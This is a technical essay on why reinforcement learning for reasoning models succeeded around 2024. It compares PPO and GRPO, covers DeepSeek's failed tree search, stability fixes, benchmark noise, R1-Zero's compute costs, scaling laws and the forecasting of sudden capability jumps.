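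Part of the cause was another practice from training on human feedback, starting the value model as a copy of a reward model. Reward models learn to score finished answers and tend to give unfinished ones low scores. The copy therefore predicted too little reward early in each answer. This made early tokens seem to do better than expected, so training favoured them at the expense of later ones. Yuan and colleagues first trained the value model until its predictions were accurate, then continued training it with a lambda of 1.0. The AIME score rose from 5.6% with ordinary PPO to 49.0%, and the gain depended on both changes.

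### Succeeding with plain PPO

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), from the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University, replicated R1-Zero using ordinary PPO without a drift penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-32B with lambda at 1.0. The model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, against 47.0% for DeepSeek's run on the same base model, a difference of a third of one problem. In smaller runs, a lambda of 0.95 made the reward rise slowly and fluctuate, and adding the drift penalty lowered the scores.

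Hu and colleagues stress that they needed only a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps. But each of their steps used 128 questions with 64 rollouts per question, so their 1,200 steps used about 9.8 million rollouts. If DeepSeek's run used batches the same size as R1-Zero's, its roughly 10,000 steps used about 5 million. The result shows that PPO works, but it doesn't show that PPO learns more from each rollout.

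Together with DeepSeek's own comparison, this rules out GRPO as the breakthrough, and smaller experiments support that conclusion. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the number game Countdown reached a reward of 0.567 with PPO and 0.575 with GRPO. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026), GRPO often collapsed when used to train models that search for information, while PPO did not.

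Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) simplified GRPO further in *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* by removing its limit on how far one batch can move the model. This left REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, with GRPO's group average as its baseline. On five English mathematics tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 38.3%, compared with 37.3% under ordinary GRPO and 32.8% before training. When they also removed the baseline, it averaged only 30.9%. Ignoring wrong answers did the most harm to a smaller Qwen model, which fell from 19.8% to 17.0%.

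These models wrote at most 512 tokens per answer, so the limit might still matter in longer runs. But it has no effect when the software makes only one update per batch, as Hu and colleagues did when training their language model, because the model being updated is then the same one that wrote the rollouts.

### DeepSeek's attempt at tree search

AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search to explore possible moves, focusing on those that a value network rated highly. Its successor AlphaZero trained its network to imitate the search's choices, which improved the next search. Monte Carlo tree search was an obvious candidate for reasoning, since a proof or calculation also consists of steps.

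DeepSeek tried it early in the R1 project. The researchers prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps with tags, and a value model guided a search through possible continuations. They trained both models on the answers it found and repeated the process. *DeepSeek-R1* gives two main reasons for the failure:

- A chess position offers a few dozen moves, but text can continue in vastly more ways. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each step, and the model then tended to get stuck on solutions that no small change could improve.
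- The value model steers every step of the search, and DeepSeek found it hard to train one that could judge individual steps. Without a better value model in each round, the process did not keep improving as AlphaGo had.

PPO had the second problem too. DeepSeek still thinks that tree search can improve a finished model's answers, and it does not take its own failure as proof that the training method cannot work. But R1-Zero succeeded without tree search, so laboratories did not have to solve it first, though some may have lost time on it.

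### The view from March 2024

Six months before o1, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), a group mostly at Meta, tested whether the choice of algorithm mattered. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, they trained Llama 2 models on grade-school math problems with three methods. The first was expert iteration, which is close to Zelikman and colleagues' method from 2022. The second was PPO. The third was return-conditioned learning, in which the model learns from steps labelled good or bad and is then asked for good ones. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems the models solved at the first attempt.

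| Method | 7B, fine-tuned on solutions first | 13B, fine-tuned on solutions first | 7B, no fine-tuning first | 13B, no fine-tuning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 41 | 48 | 5 | 3 |
| Expert iteration | 48 | 53 | 31 | 40 |
| PPO | 44 | 51 | 32 | 41 |
| Return-conditioned | 45 | 51 | not reported | not reported |

All the methods ended within a few points of one another. PPO stopped improving after about 60,000 rollouts, and extra rewards for good intermediate steps barely helped. Havrilla and colleagues concluded that the models hardly explored beyond solutions they could already produce, and that progress would require new techniques for "complex, rich exploration".

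Later work on sharpening supported their diagnosis, also finding that training mostly draws on what a model can already do. But R1-Zero succeeded without the remedy they suggested, a special exploration technique. It sampled answers in the ordinary way from a much stronger base model, on harder problems and with a much higher limit on answer length. Three different algorithms brought Llama 2 to about the same level, which is good evidence that something other than the algorithm was limiting it.

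The study also suggests that part of the later stability came from better base models. Havrilla and colleagues needed a drift penalty with a weight of 0.05 to stop PPO from collapsing after about a hundred updates. DeepSeek used a weight of 0.001, and Hu and colleagues used no penalty. Models that had not been fine-tuned first often collapsed unless Havrilla's team sampled at a temperature of 0.2, which makes the attempts very similar and leaves less to learn from. DeepSeek sampled at 1.0 when training R1-Zero, which also started from an untuned base model. The algorithms differ too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

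### Stability problems that needed solving

Simple algorithms still needed careful tuning, and DeepSeek did some of it before releasing R1. The limit on how much one batch can change a token's probability is usually 20%, but in the first round of R1's reinforcement learning, DeepSeek let a token become 11 times as probable before the limit applied. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, a lower limit discards the learning signal from many tokens and hurts performance, while a higher one can make training unstable.

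A tight limit holds back rare choices most, so it also contributes to a loss of variety as the model grows steadily more certain of its favourite approach. Once its rollouts are nearly identical, GRPO has little to learn from. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, raises the upper limit and skips groups in which every rollout has the same result. Verma notes that DAPO beat DeepSeek's AIME result in half the steps, while the same team's plain GRPO run scored far lower and collapsed. In Verma's own work on a search agent, variety collapsed at step 30, and raising the upper limit was not enough to fix it.

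Another problem is that laboratories use one program to generate rollouts quickly and another to train the model, and the two can compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The training program then updates the model as if it had chosen its tokens with slightly different probabilities than it did. Lambert's *Lecture 5* describes how the Chinese company MiniMax traced such a mismatch in June 2025 to low numerical precision in the model's last layer, and fixed it by computing that layer with 32-bit numbers.

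In mixture-of-experts models, a small update can send a token to different experts and sharply change its probability. Verma credits GSPO, another variant of GRPO, with preventing the resulting training collapses by comparing the probabilities of whole answers instead of single tokens.

Lambert lists better stability, good base models and checkable tasks among the reasons reinforcement learning works now, though he considers loss of variety an open problem. He also notes that many developers dropped the drift penalty for mathematics, but that it is returning for long tasks in which a model uses tools. However, most of the published fixes date from 2025, after R1, so they can explain why the method became reliable for many laboratories but not why it first worked.

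### Gains that disappear on retesting

Many papers in 2025 claimed to improve on DeepSeek's algorithm. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested many of the resulting models under the same conditions. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so each is worth 3.3 points. Changing only the random seed could move a model's score by up to 15 points, and changing the hardware could move it by up to 8.

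The researchers therefore averaged ten runs per model. A small model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's answers scored 28.7% on AIME 2024. Developers had claimed large gains for three versions trained further with reinforcement learning, but these scored between 28.9% and 31.3%, which was not a significant improvement. Of the versions of this model they tested, only DeepScaleR improved reliably across the benchmarks, scoring 37.0% on AIME 2024.

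Gains were clearer for models trained directly from a base model, but some still shrank when retested. Liu and colleagues' version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained with corrected GRPO, had scored 43.3% on AIME 2024 in a single run. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 28.0%, compared with 20.7% for the base model. On AIME 2025 the two models were nearly equal, at 8.8% and 8.7%. The smaller Open-Reasoner-Zero model, trained with plain PPO, had results among the most reliable in the comparison. It scored 19.7% on AIME 2024 and 15.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 3.3% and 0% for its base model.

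Noise of this size makes it hard to trust most claims that one algorithm beats another by a few points, including some of the close comparisons above, but it cannot explain R1-Zero's 62-point gain.

### An earlier date or a lower cost

PPO was available from 2017, and REINFORCE and the formula containing lambda are older, so labs did not need to wait for a new algorithm. GRPO came too late to explain OpenAI's results, and DeepSeek's early runs on small models failed even though the company already had GRPO.

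Better algorithms mainly lowered the cost of training. In Havrilla and colleagues' experiments, expert iteration generated about ten times as many rollouts as PPO in roughly the same training time, about a day, largely because PPO used so much memory. For a model as large as DeepSeek-V3, a company might be able to afford the run only without a value model. Recipes also differ in the best performance they can reach, which matters more as laboratories spend more on training.

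Poor settings could still have delayed success by misleading researchers. A laboratory that tried long answers with PPO's defaults would have seen the answers get shorter and the scores fall, and might have blamed reinforcement learning rather than the settings. This is plausible for groups that took their settings from training on human feedback, but less so for OpenAI, where John Schulman, who was lead author on the papers that introduced both PPO and the formula containing lambda, still worked in 2023.

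## More computing power spent on reinforcement learning

Better algorithms made training cheaper, so laboratories could afford more of it. The extra training may itself explain why reinforcement learning on reasoning began to succeed. On this view, the method already worked in 2022, but it produces large gains only after a very long run, and nobody had paid for one. A laboratory willing to spend enough would have succeeded years earlier with the model and algorithm it already had.

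Computing power explains the progress after o1 much better than it explains o1 itself. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for about $200,000, which a large laboratory could have afforded long before 2024.

### What R1-Zero's run cost

Training R1-Zero on 5.3 million rollouts took 512 Nvidia H800 processors about 198 hours, or a little over eight days. That is about 101,000 GPU-hours, each being one processor running for one hour. *DeepSeek-R1* calculates the costs at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

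| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating examples for supervised fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Each training step took just over a minute, and each rollout cost about 4 cents. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts R1-Zero's run at 3.75% of the computing used to pre-train its base model, DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* gives the cost of training DeepSeek-V3 as about $6 million at the same hourly price.

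Before DeepSeek published its costs, outside estimates were higher. Epoch AI's article cites Ege Erdil's estimate of about $1 million for R1's reinforcement learning, based on about 2 trillion generated tokens. R1-Zero generated at most about 211 billion tokens, the total if every rollout had reached the length limit, and R1's own run took fewer GPU-hours than R1-Zero's.

The earlier public attempts were much smaller. In experiments by Havrilla and colleagues in early 2024, PPO stopped improving the models after about 60,000 rollouts, roughly one ninetieth of R1-Zero's total. Tülu 3 made its small gain within a day and then began to lose other abilities. More of the same training would probably not have helped in either case.

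### The same run at 2022 prices

A laboratory in 2022 would have paid more for a run of R1-Zero's size. It would probably have used Nvidia's A100 processors, which do this kind of arithmetic about a third as fast as the H800. A model like GPT-3 would also have needed more calculation, because it uses all 175 billion of its parameters for each token, while DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion. Together these differences multiply the GPU-hours by about 15, which brings the price to roughly $3 million at $2 per hour. GPT-3 also uses a lot of memory for long answers, which would have raised the price further.

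A university group could not have afforded the $3 million run, but OpenAI could have. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Even if its 2022 budget had been only a hundredth of that, or $50 million, the run would have used 6% of it. However, GPT-3 would probably have learned little from the run, because it so rarely solved competition problems.

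### The experiments behind the final run

Supporters of the argument can reply that $202,000 is the cost of repeating a method that already works. DeepSeek first had to find that method, and its cost table excludes its preparatory experiments on a model with 30 billion parameters, its failed runs on smaller models, and its attempt at tree search.

Such hidden costs may be large. Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' total spending on computing for research and development went to the final training of released models. The share was 9.6% for OpenAI, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, with wide margins of error. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

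If DeepSeek's $294,000 was a similar share of its spending on R1's development, developing R1 cost $1.3 million to $3.1 million in total. The same calculation for the base model gives $27 million to $63 million. These figures are rough because Denain and Wu's shares cover all kinds of training and DeepSeek may have worked differently. By these estimates, nearly all the money went to the base model, so a supporter who counts that cost is in effect arguing that base models were not good enough before 2024.

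The computing power needed for exploration may still have delayed OpenAI. It had to test many ideas without knowing which would work, whereas a company that follows others can skip experiments whose results it already knows. Noam Brown recalls that OpenAI was short of computing power in 2023. Epoch AI notes that even the more open developers have not disclosed their research costs, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much this slowed the work.

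### Gains from much smaller runs

Some evidence from OpenAI also counts against the claim that gains appear only after a huge run. When OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, it showed a chart of AIME scores against training compute. The final o3 had used ten times as much compute as the final o1. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had used only about a thousandth as much as the final o1, yet it scored around 25%, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o.

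OpenAI did not explain exactly what the chart measures. Epoch AI thinks it must be reinforcement learning alone, since a model with so little total training could hardly solve any AIME problems. If so, a strong model needed very little reinforcement learning to show a clear gain. OpenAI may have first taught the model to reason at length by other means, so that small run may not explain the whole rise above GPT-4o.

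Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning needed even less. Its reinforcement learning lasted 90 steps, each with 64 problems and 8 rollouts per problem. That makes about 46,000 rollouts, fewer than Havrilla and colleagues used, and Epoch AI estimates that this took less than 0.01% as much computing power as pre-training. Reinforcement learning for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra took about 140,000 hours on H100 processors, still under 1% of the computing power used to pre-train its original base model. But both companies had first fine-tuned their models on long chains of thought from existing reasoning models, which was impossible before such models existed.

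Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that all companies were still spending little on the reinforcement learning stage, and that raising this spending from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He did not say which models, if any, he had in mind. By his figures, which fit DeepSeek's, the method was cheap at first.

### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues, a group mostly from Meta and American universities, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how scores rise with reinforcement learning. That is about four times as many hours as R1-Zero's run used, and their processors, Nvidia's GB200s, were newer and faster. Most of their experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters, which they had first fine-tuned on examples of reasoning. They trained it on about 52,000 mathematics problems and held back another 1,000 to test it. Every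 100 training steps, the model answered each test problem 16 times, and its score was the average share of right answers.

They found that the score follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of the computing used:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the score after C GPU-hours, and R₀ is the starting score. A is the ceiling the score approaches with unlimited training. C_mid is the number of GPU-hours after which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is around that point.

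Suppose a model starts at 0.20, its ceiling is 0.60 and the midpoint is 4,000 hours. With B = 1, the score after 16,000 hours is

0.20 + 0.40 / (1 + 4,000/16,000) = 0.20 + 0.40/1.25 = 0.52

The table gives the scores for other amounts of training, and for a steeper curve.

| GPU-hours | Score with B = 1 | Score with B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 4,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
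| 16,000 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 64,000 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

With B = 1, going from 4,000 to 16,000 hours adds 12 points. Going from 16,000 to 64,000 adds fewer than 6, although it takes four times as many additional hours.

In Khatri and colleagues' largest experiments, B was between 1.65 and 2.44 for mathematics, closer to the right-hand column. On such a curve, a laboratory that gave up after 1,000 hours would see a gain of about 2 points and might decide that the method hardly works. The real runs in these experiments did not start so slowly. The score rose quickly, almost in a straight line, during roughly the first 1,500 hours, a period that Khatri and colleagues usually left out when they fitted the curve. The curve's slow start is therefore not a good reason to think that small budgets hid the method's promise before 2024.

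The curve predicted the later part of training well. In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and then trained up to 100,000. The score stayed close to the curve, which had a ceiling of about 0.645. They also fitted a power law, the kind of formula researchers normally use for pre-training, to the same hours. Its ceiling was 1.0, which would mean that the model eventually solved every problem every time.

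### What raises the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues found that recipes have different performance ceilings, so a laboratory with a poor recipe may not catch up by training for longer. They compared their own recipe, ScaleRL, with versions of the DeepSeek, Mistral, MiniMax and DAPO recipes. ScaleRL had the highest ceiling, at 0.61. The version of DeepSeek's recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more answers reached the length limit.

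A small change in numerical precision had one of the largest effects. MiniMax's fix, which computes the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers, raised the estimated ceiling on performance from 0.52 to 0.61. According to the fitted curves, the model would not have reached 0.61 without the fix, however long it trained.

However, the effect depended on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues removed the fix from the finished ScaleRL, the 8-billion-parameter model did almost as well, although a larger model still benefited from it. In general, undoing any one of their choices left the ceiling within about 0.02, their margin of error, and mostly made training less efficient. Several simple precautions together therefore seem to protect a run even when one is missing. A laboratory with none of them could have reached a low ceiling and mistaken it for the limit of reinforcement learning.

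Longer answers also raised the ceiling, but they slowed progress towards it. With about 14,000 tokens per answer, the ceiling was 0.610 and the midpoint came after about 2,500 hours. With about 32,000 tokens, the ceiling was 0.645, but the midpoint came after about 11,300 hours. According to the fitted curves, when the short-answer run had made half of its eventual gain, the long-answer run had made only about 6% of its own. A laboratory with little computing power would therefore have judged the shorter limit better and chosen it. Hiding the benefit of longer thinking is the most plausible way in which a lack of computing power could have held back reasoning models.

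The starting model made the largest difference. Khatri and colleagues also trained Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta that uses 17 billion parameters for each token. Its ceiling was 0.71, and it passed the smaller model's best performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A better base model would probably have helped a laboratory in 2022 more than a longer run, though both of these models are newer and had already been trained on long reasoning.

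### A straight line instead of a curve

A curve with a ceiling is hard to tell from a straight line until the run gets close to the ceiling. Cheng and colleagues compared the S-shaped law with a simpler one, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points:

R = R₀ + b log(C / C_ref)

Here b sets how much each doubling adds, and C_ref is the amount of compute at which the line passes through the starting score.

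The invented example with B = 1 shows how similar the laws can look. Its scores at 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 hours are 0.28, 0.40 and 0.52, which lie exactly on a line that rises by 0.12 with every fourfold increase in hours. Extending the line to 64,000 hours gives 0.64, which is above the ceiling, while the S-shaped law gives 0.58.

Cheng and colleagues fitted both laws to the first 200 steps of two runs on Qwen3-14B-Base, then continued the runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. One run used only mathematics problems, and the other also used coding problems. Both laws fitted the first 200 steps very well. On AIME 2024, the line rose by about 4 points per doubling of compute for the mathematics run and by nearly 7 for the run that included coding.

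After step 200, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line. The run with added code levelled off, as the S-shaped law had predicted, so the line increasingly overestimated its scores. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning. For the mathematics run's scores on one coding test, the fitted S-curve had a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint beyond a million GPU-hours, which means only that the data did not indicate where the ceiling was.

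Neither law has had a very demanding test. Cheng and colleagues extrapolated over less than a doubling of compute. Khatri and colleagues extrapolated over a doubling for their small model and not quite a tripling for Scout, while OpenAI increased compute tenfold between o1 and o3. Khatri and colleagues also took the problems for their main scores from the same collection as the training problems. Cheng and colleagues used separate tests, which may be why their results were less regular.

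There may be no single scaling law for all reinforcement learning. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) examined training in the video game Craftax. Formulas fitted the results accurately, but no single straight-line law described the best use of compute throughout training, and the paper argues against expecting one for every task. Playing a game is very different from solving mathematics problems, but laboratories now train language models on increasingly varied tasks, so the warning may apply to them too.

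### Growth since o1

OpenAI released o3, with its tenfold increase in training compute, about four months after the full version of o1. Khatri and colleagues report a similar increase between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. *How Well Does RL Scale* suggests another tenfold increase between o3 and GPT-5. OpenAI has not disclosed that figure, so the estimate is based on token use. To reach the same scores on two tests, o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5, just as o1 needs about three times as many as o3. On these estimates, ten times as much training improves scores about as much as letting the older model write three times as long.

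These increases were possible because reinforcement learning started with so little computing power. R1-Zero's run used 3.75% as much as the pre-training of its base model, so it could grow about 27-fold before the two were equal, and two tenfold increases would take it well past that point. In June 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, laboratories were still spending little on reinforcement learning compared with pre-training. Epoch AI expected the rapid growth to slow to about fourfold a year once reinforcement learning caught up with the largest training runs.

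Figures for 2026 are less informative about reinforcement learning, because companies mostly give totals that combine it with pre-training. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trained its *Composer 2.5* on top of an existing Moonshot model and says it is training a much larger successor with ten times as much compute in total. Anthropic's chief science officer said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). That limit is about 33 times Epoch AI's figure for DeepSeek-V3.

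### Starting the training and scaling it up

SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. If so, better pre-training cannot explain the improvement from o1 in 2024 to GPT-5, and the most obvious cause is the growth in reinforcement learning. Better problems and algorithms must have contributed too, since OpenAI was improving these at the same time.

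Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes the step from GPT-4o to o1 to a major algorithmic innovation rather than a large increase in training compute. "Algorithmic" here covers the whole idea of training a model to reason at length, not only the choice between PPO and GRPO. The chart with o1's earliest version supports this, because the model was already well above GPT-4o after a thousandth of the final compute.

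Computing power mattered more for groups outside the leading laboratories. Most universities could not spend $202,000 on a single run, let alone on the failed runs before it, so they had little chance of finding the recipe first. Once DeepSeek published it, they could test it on small models with much less computing power. Even ProRL's long run, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, used only about 16,000 GPU-hours.

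Those groups are now falling behind again. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk from November 2026, Lambert says that complete post-training at the frontier is moving out of their reach because of the resources it needs, much as pre-training did at the start of 2023.

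## What each explanation implies about predicting sudden jumps

Andrej Karpathy followed the field more closely than most people, yet a few weeks before o1 he still saw no convincing case of large-scale reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain. Each explanation of the timing suggests a different measurement that might have changed his mind. Several of these measurements show where a gain is likely, but none reliably predicts when it will come.

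### Jumps and faster trends

A jump is a gain much larger than expected from the earlier trend and its usual variation. If the best score on a test has risen by about 5 points a year, give or take 3, a 30-point gain from a single model is a jump. A lasting increase in the yearly rate is a faster trend rather than a jump.

A one-time jump and a lasting increase in the rate of improvement are hard to tell apart soon after the change. Suppose an index rises by 8 points a year. A single jump of 10 points, followed by the old rate, leaves it permanently 10 points above the old trend. If the rate instead increases to 15 points a year, the index is 7 points above the old trend after one year and 14 after two. At about 17 months the lead is 10 points in both cases, so telling them apart requires earlier or later measurements.

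A forecaster may want to know whether a gain will come, when it will come, or how large it will be. Researchers had long suspected that reinforcement learning would work on language models, so many of them were right about whether a gain would come. The date was harder to predict. In late 2021 Noam Brown thought a general method for reasoning was a long way off, but about two years later he had convincing evidence of one. The size was even harder to predict. Tülu 3 used essentially the same training loop as R1-Zero but gained a few points while R1-Zero gained 62, although Tülu 3's test was easier.

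### Sudden in training, between models or on publication

A gain can be sudden within one training run, between one model and the next, or only for outsiders when a lab publishes. The public saw AIME scores go from GPT-4o's 9.3% to o1's 74.4% in a single announcement, but OpenAI's staff had watched the evidence build up since at least the autumn of 2023, and an early version of o1 scored about 25%. R1-Zero's score rose over thousands of steps, with one visible jump when DeepSeek raised the length limit at step 8,200.

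Much of the surprise in September 2024 therefore came from secrecy. For most of a year, someone inside OpenAI could have extrapolated from a curve that outsiders could only guess existed.

### Abrupt learning within a run

Some abilities do appear abruptly during training. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RL Grokking Recipe* using Manufactoria, a puzzle game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a new programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions in pre-training. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept any tape that contains a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed every puzzle in this family, even with 128 tries at each.

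Ordinary GRPO made no progress because every rollout was wrong. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. That reward stopped rising after about 100 steps, and the model still almost never wrote a fully correct program. They then switched back to rewarding only fully correct programs. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps before rising sharply, and the finished model solved the whole family of problems.

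A simple calculation shows why a long flat stretch can come before a steep rise. Take a model with a single adjustable number that decides how often it uses the right approach, and call its success rate p. The gradient of p is p(1 − p). Each update moves the number in proportion to that gradient, and the effect of the move on p is again proportional to the gradient. In suitable units of time, this gives

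rate of change of p = p²(1 − p)²

The table divides up the time such a model takes to go from 0.1% to 90%.

| Success rate | Share of the time |
|---|---|
| From 0.1% to 1% | 88% |
| From 1% to 10% | 9% |
| From 10% to 90% | 3% |

Real models have billions of parameters, and GRPO shortens the wait by giving extra weight to rare right answers. But the wait has the same cause, which is that the model learns from its right answers and has hardly any at the start.

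Some runs with a long flat stretch never end in success. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, partial credit rose a little and levelled off, and the model never fully solved a puzzle. Sun and colleagues also tried training the model on other puzzle families first. Practice on a family that involved matching patterns led to success on the harder family, but practice on one that was about as difficult and involved comparing numbers did not. A forecaster would have needed to know which skills the families shared as well as how hard they were.

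*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) explains when training progresses steadily and when it comes in jumps. It analyses a small network that already knows each individual step and has to learn to chain steps together. If the training problems need L₁, L₂, L₃ steps and so on, the pattern depends on the ratio of each length to the one before. With small ratios, progress on each length makes the next one learnable before the learning signal fades, and the reward rises steadily. With large ratios, the model masters one length, makes no visible progress for a long time, and then jumps to the next. Experiments on multiplying long numbers showed the same pattern. A mixture with many lengths gave steady progress, while a mixture with wide gaps gave long plateaus that ended in a late jump or never ended.

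This also explains how single tasks can jump while averages rise smoothly. Suppose a test has 1,000 tasks and the model learns each one abruptly, at times spread evenly over 10,000 training steps. The average then rises by about one percentage point every 100 steps, with no visible jump. But if 300 of the tasks depend on the same missing skill, the average can rise by 30 points at once. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend separately tracking the problems that strong models always fail.

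### Scoring that exaggerates jumps

Some jumps come from the way researchers measure performance. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in 2023 about abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) says that the three researchers found mostly gradual improvement when they replaced all-or-nothing measures with smoother ones, though they accepted that some real jumps might exist. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplest version of the argument, in which a hidden score rises steadily with the logarithm of a model's size, but the test reports only whether the score has passed a threshold. The reported result jumps from 0 to 1 at that threshold, even though the hidden score is still rising at the same steady rate.

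Long solutions have a similar effect. If a problem takes 20 steps and any wrong step spoils the answer, the chance of a right answer is the accuracy per step raised to the power of 20.

| Accuracy per step | Right answers |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

On this simple picture, GPT-4o's 9.3% on AIME corresponds to 88.8% accuracy per step, and o1's 74.4% corresponds to 98.5%. Errors per step therefore fell from about 11% to 1.5%, which is already a large gain, though the scoring made it look much larger than the rise in per-step accuracy does.

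Later work found jumps that smoother scoring did not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested saved versions of models on multiple-choice questions and measured the probability they gave to the right choice. Performance still began to rise only after the pre-training loss, the usual measure of prediction error, had fallen below a certain point. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small networks that differed only in their random seed, testing them on adding longer numbers than they had trained on. Their results fell into clusters even with a continuous measure of error. For a task like this, a forecast for a single run can at best give the probability of each outcome.

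Researchers also disagree about what counts as a sudden jump. Schaeffer's group used a numerical score for how sudden an improvement is. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points out that four models with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below the group's cut-off, although the last step is plainly a leap. For many purposes, the all-or-nothing measure is the right one. A program that almost runs is of little use, and someone worried about a dangerous ability wants to know when a model will carry out the whole task.

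### The field as a whole

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. The best score on it rose by about 8 points a year until roughly April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. This looks more like a faster trend than a jump. The timing fits the arrival of reasoning models only loosely, because the estimated change came five months before o1's release.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that most people expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to happen within six to eighteen. Todd was more optimistic than most, but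 he predicted that models would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. They reached 94% by September.

Forecasters could also overestimate the pace of progress. AI 2027, published in 2025, is a detailed scenario of very fast progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of AI 2027's authors, found that the scenario's numerical measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised this estimate to about 75%.

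Epoch AI's index and these records combine the effects of post-training with those of better pre-training, longer thinking and better tools. A person could therefore forecast the overall pace well without knowing which method would produce the next large gain.

### What to measure beforehand

| Explanation | What to measure | What it would predict | What would still surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | pass@k on the target problems | Which problems training can improve | Gains that start from easier problems |
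| Checking habits | How often the base model catches its own errors | Which of two equally good models gains more | Gains without visible checking |
| Longer answers | The cost of sampling long rollouts | When training on longer tasks becomes affordable | A much cheaper way to sample |
| Checkable tasks | New graders and training environments | Which subjects improve next | A learned judge that becomes good enough |
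| Algorithms | Small runs that compare recipes | Little, until the recipe exists | Most breakthroughs |
| Computing power | The early part of a run with a fixed recipe | The size of further gains | A new recipe, or effects on other tasks |
| Belief and priorities | The gap between ordinary and best achievable scores | That a gain is available | Who will obtain it, and when |

A base model's habits are easy to measure. For Gandhi and colleagues' two small models, the frequency of checking and backtracking before training would have predicted which model did better after training, while their initial scores did not. The same count can mislead on mathematics, because most of the base models that Kou and colleagues examined improved greatly without ever learning to write "wait". Inserting an error into a half-finished solution and seeing whether the model reacts is a better test than counting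 words.

Cost estimates can show when training on longer answers becomes affordable. R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts cost about $202,000. None was longer than about 65,000 tokens, and the length limits kept the average to at most about 40,000. The same number of rollouts with a million tokens each would cost at least 25 times as much, or $5 million, and more in practice because each token costs more to produce in a long text. A large laboratory could pay that, so the cost would not make a sudden gain on tasks of this length surprising. The estimate does not show whether the training would work.

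New graders are a more specific warning, since they show which subject might improve. The warning can also be precise. *Rate or Fate?* added noise to the rewards for programming tasks and found that training switched from helping to harming at the error rate its formula predicts. A small improvement in a learned judge could therefore make a failing method work, and someone who had seen only the earlier failures would have had no reason to expect the change.

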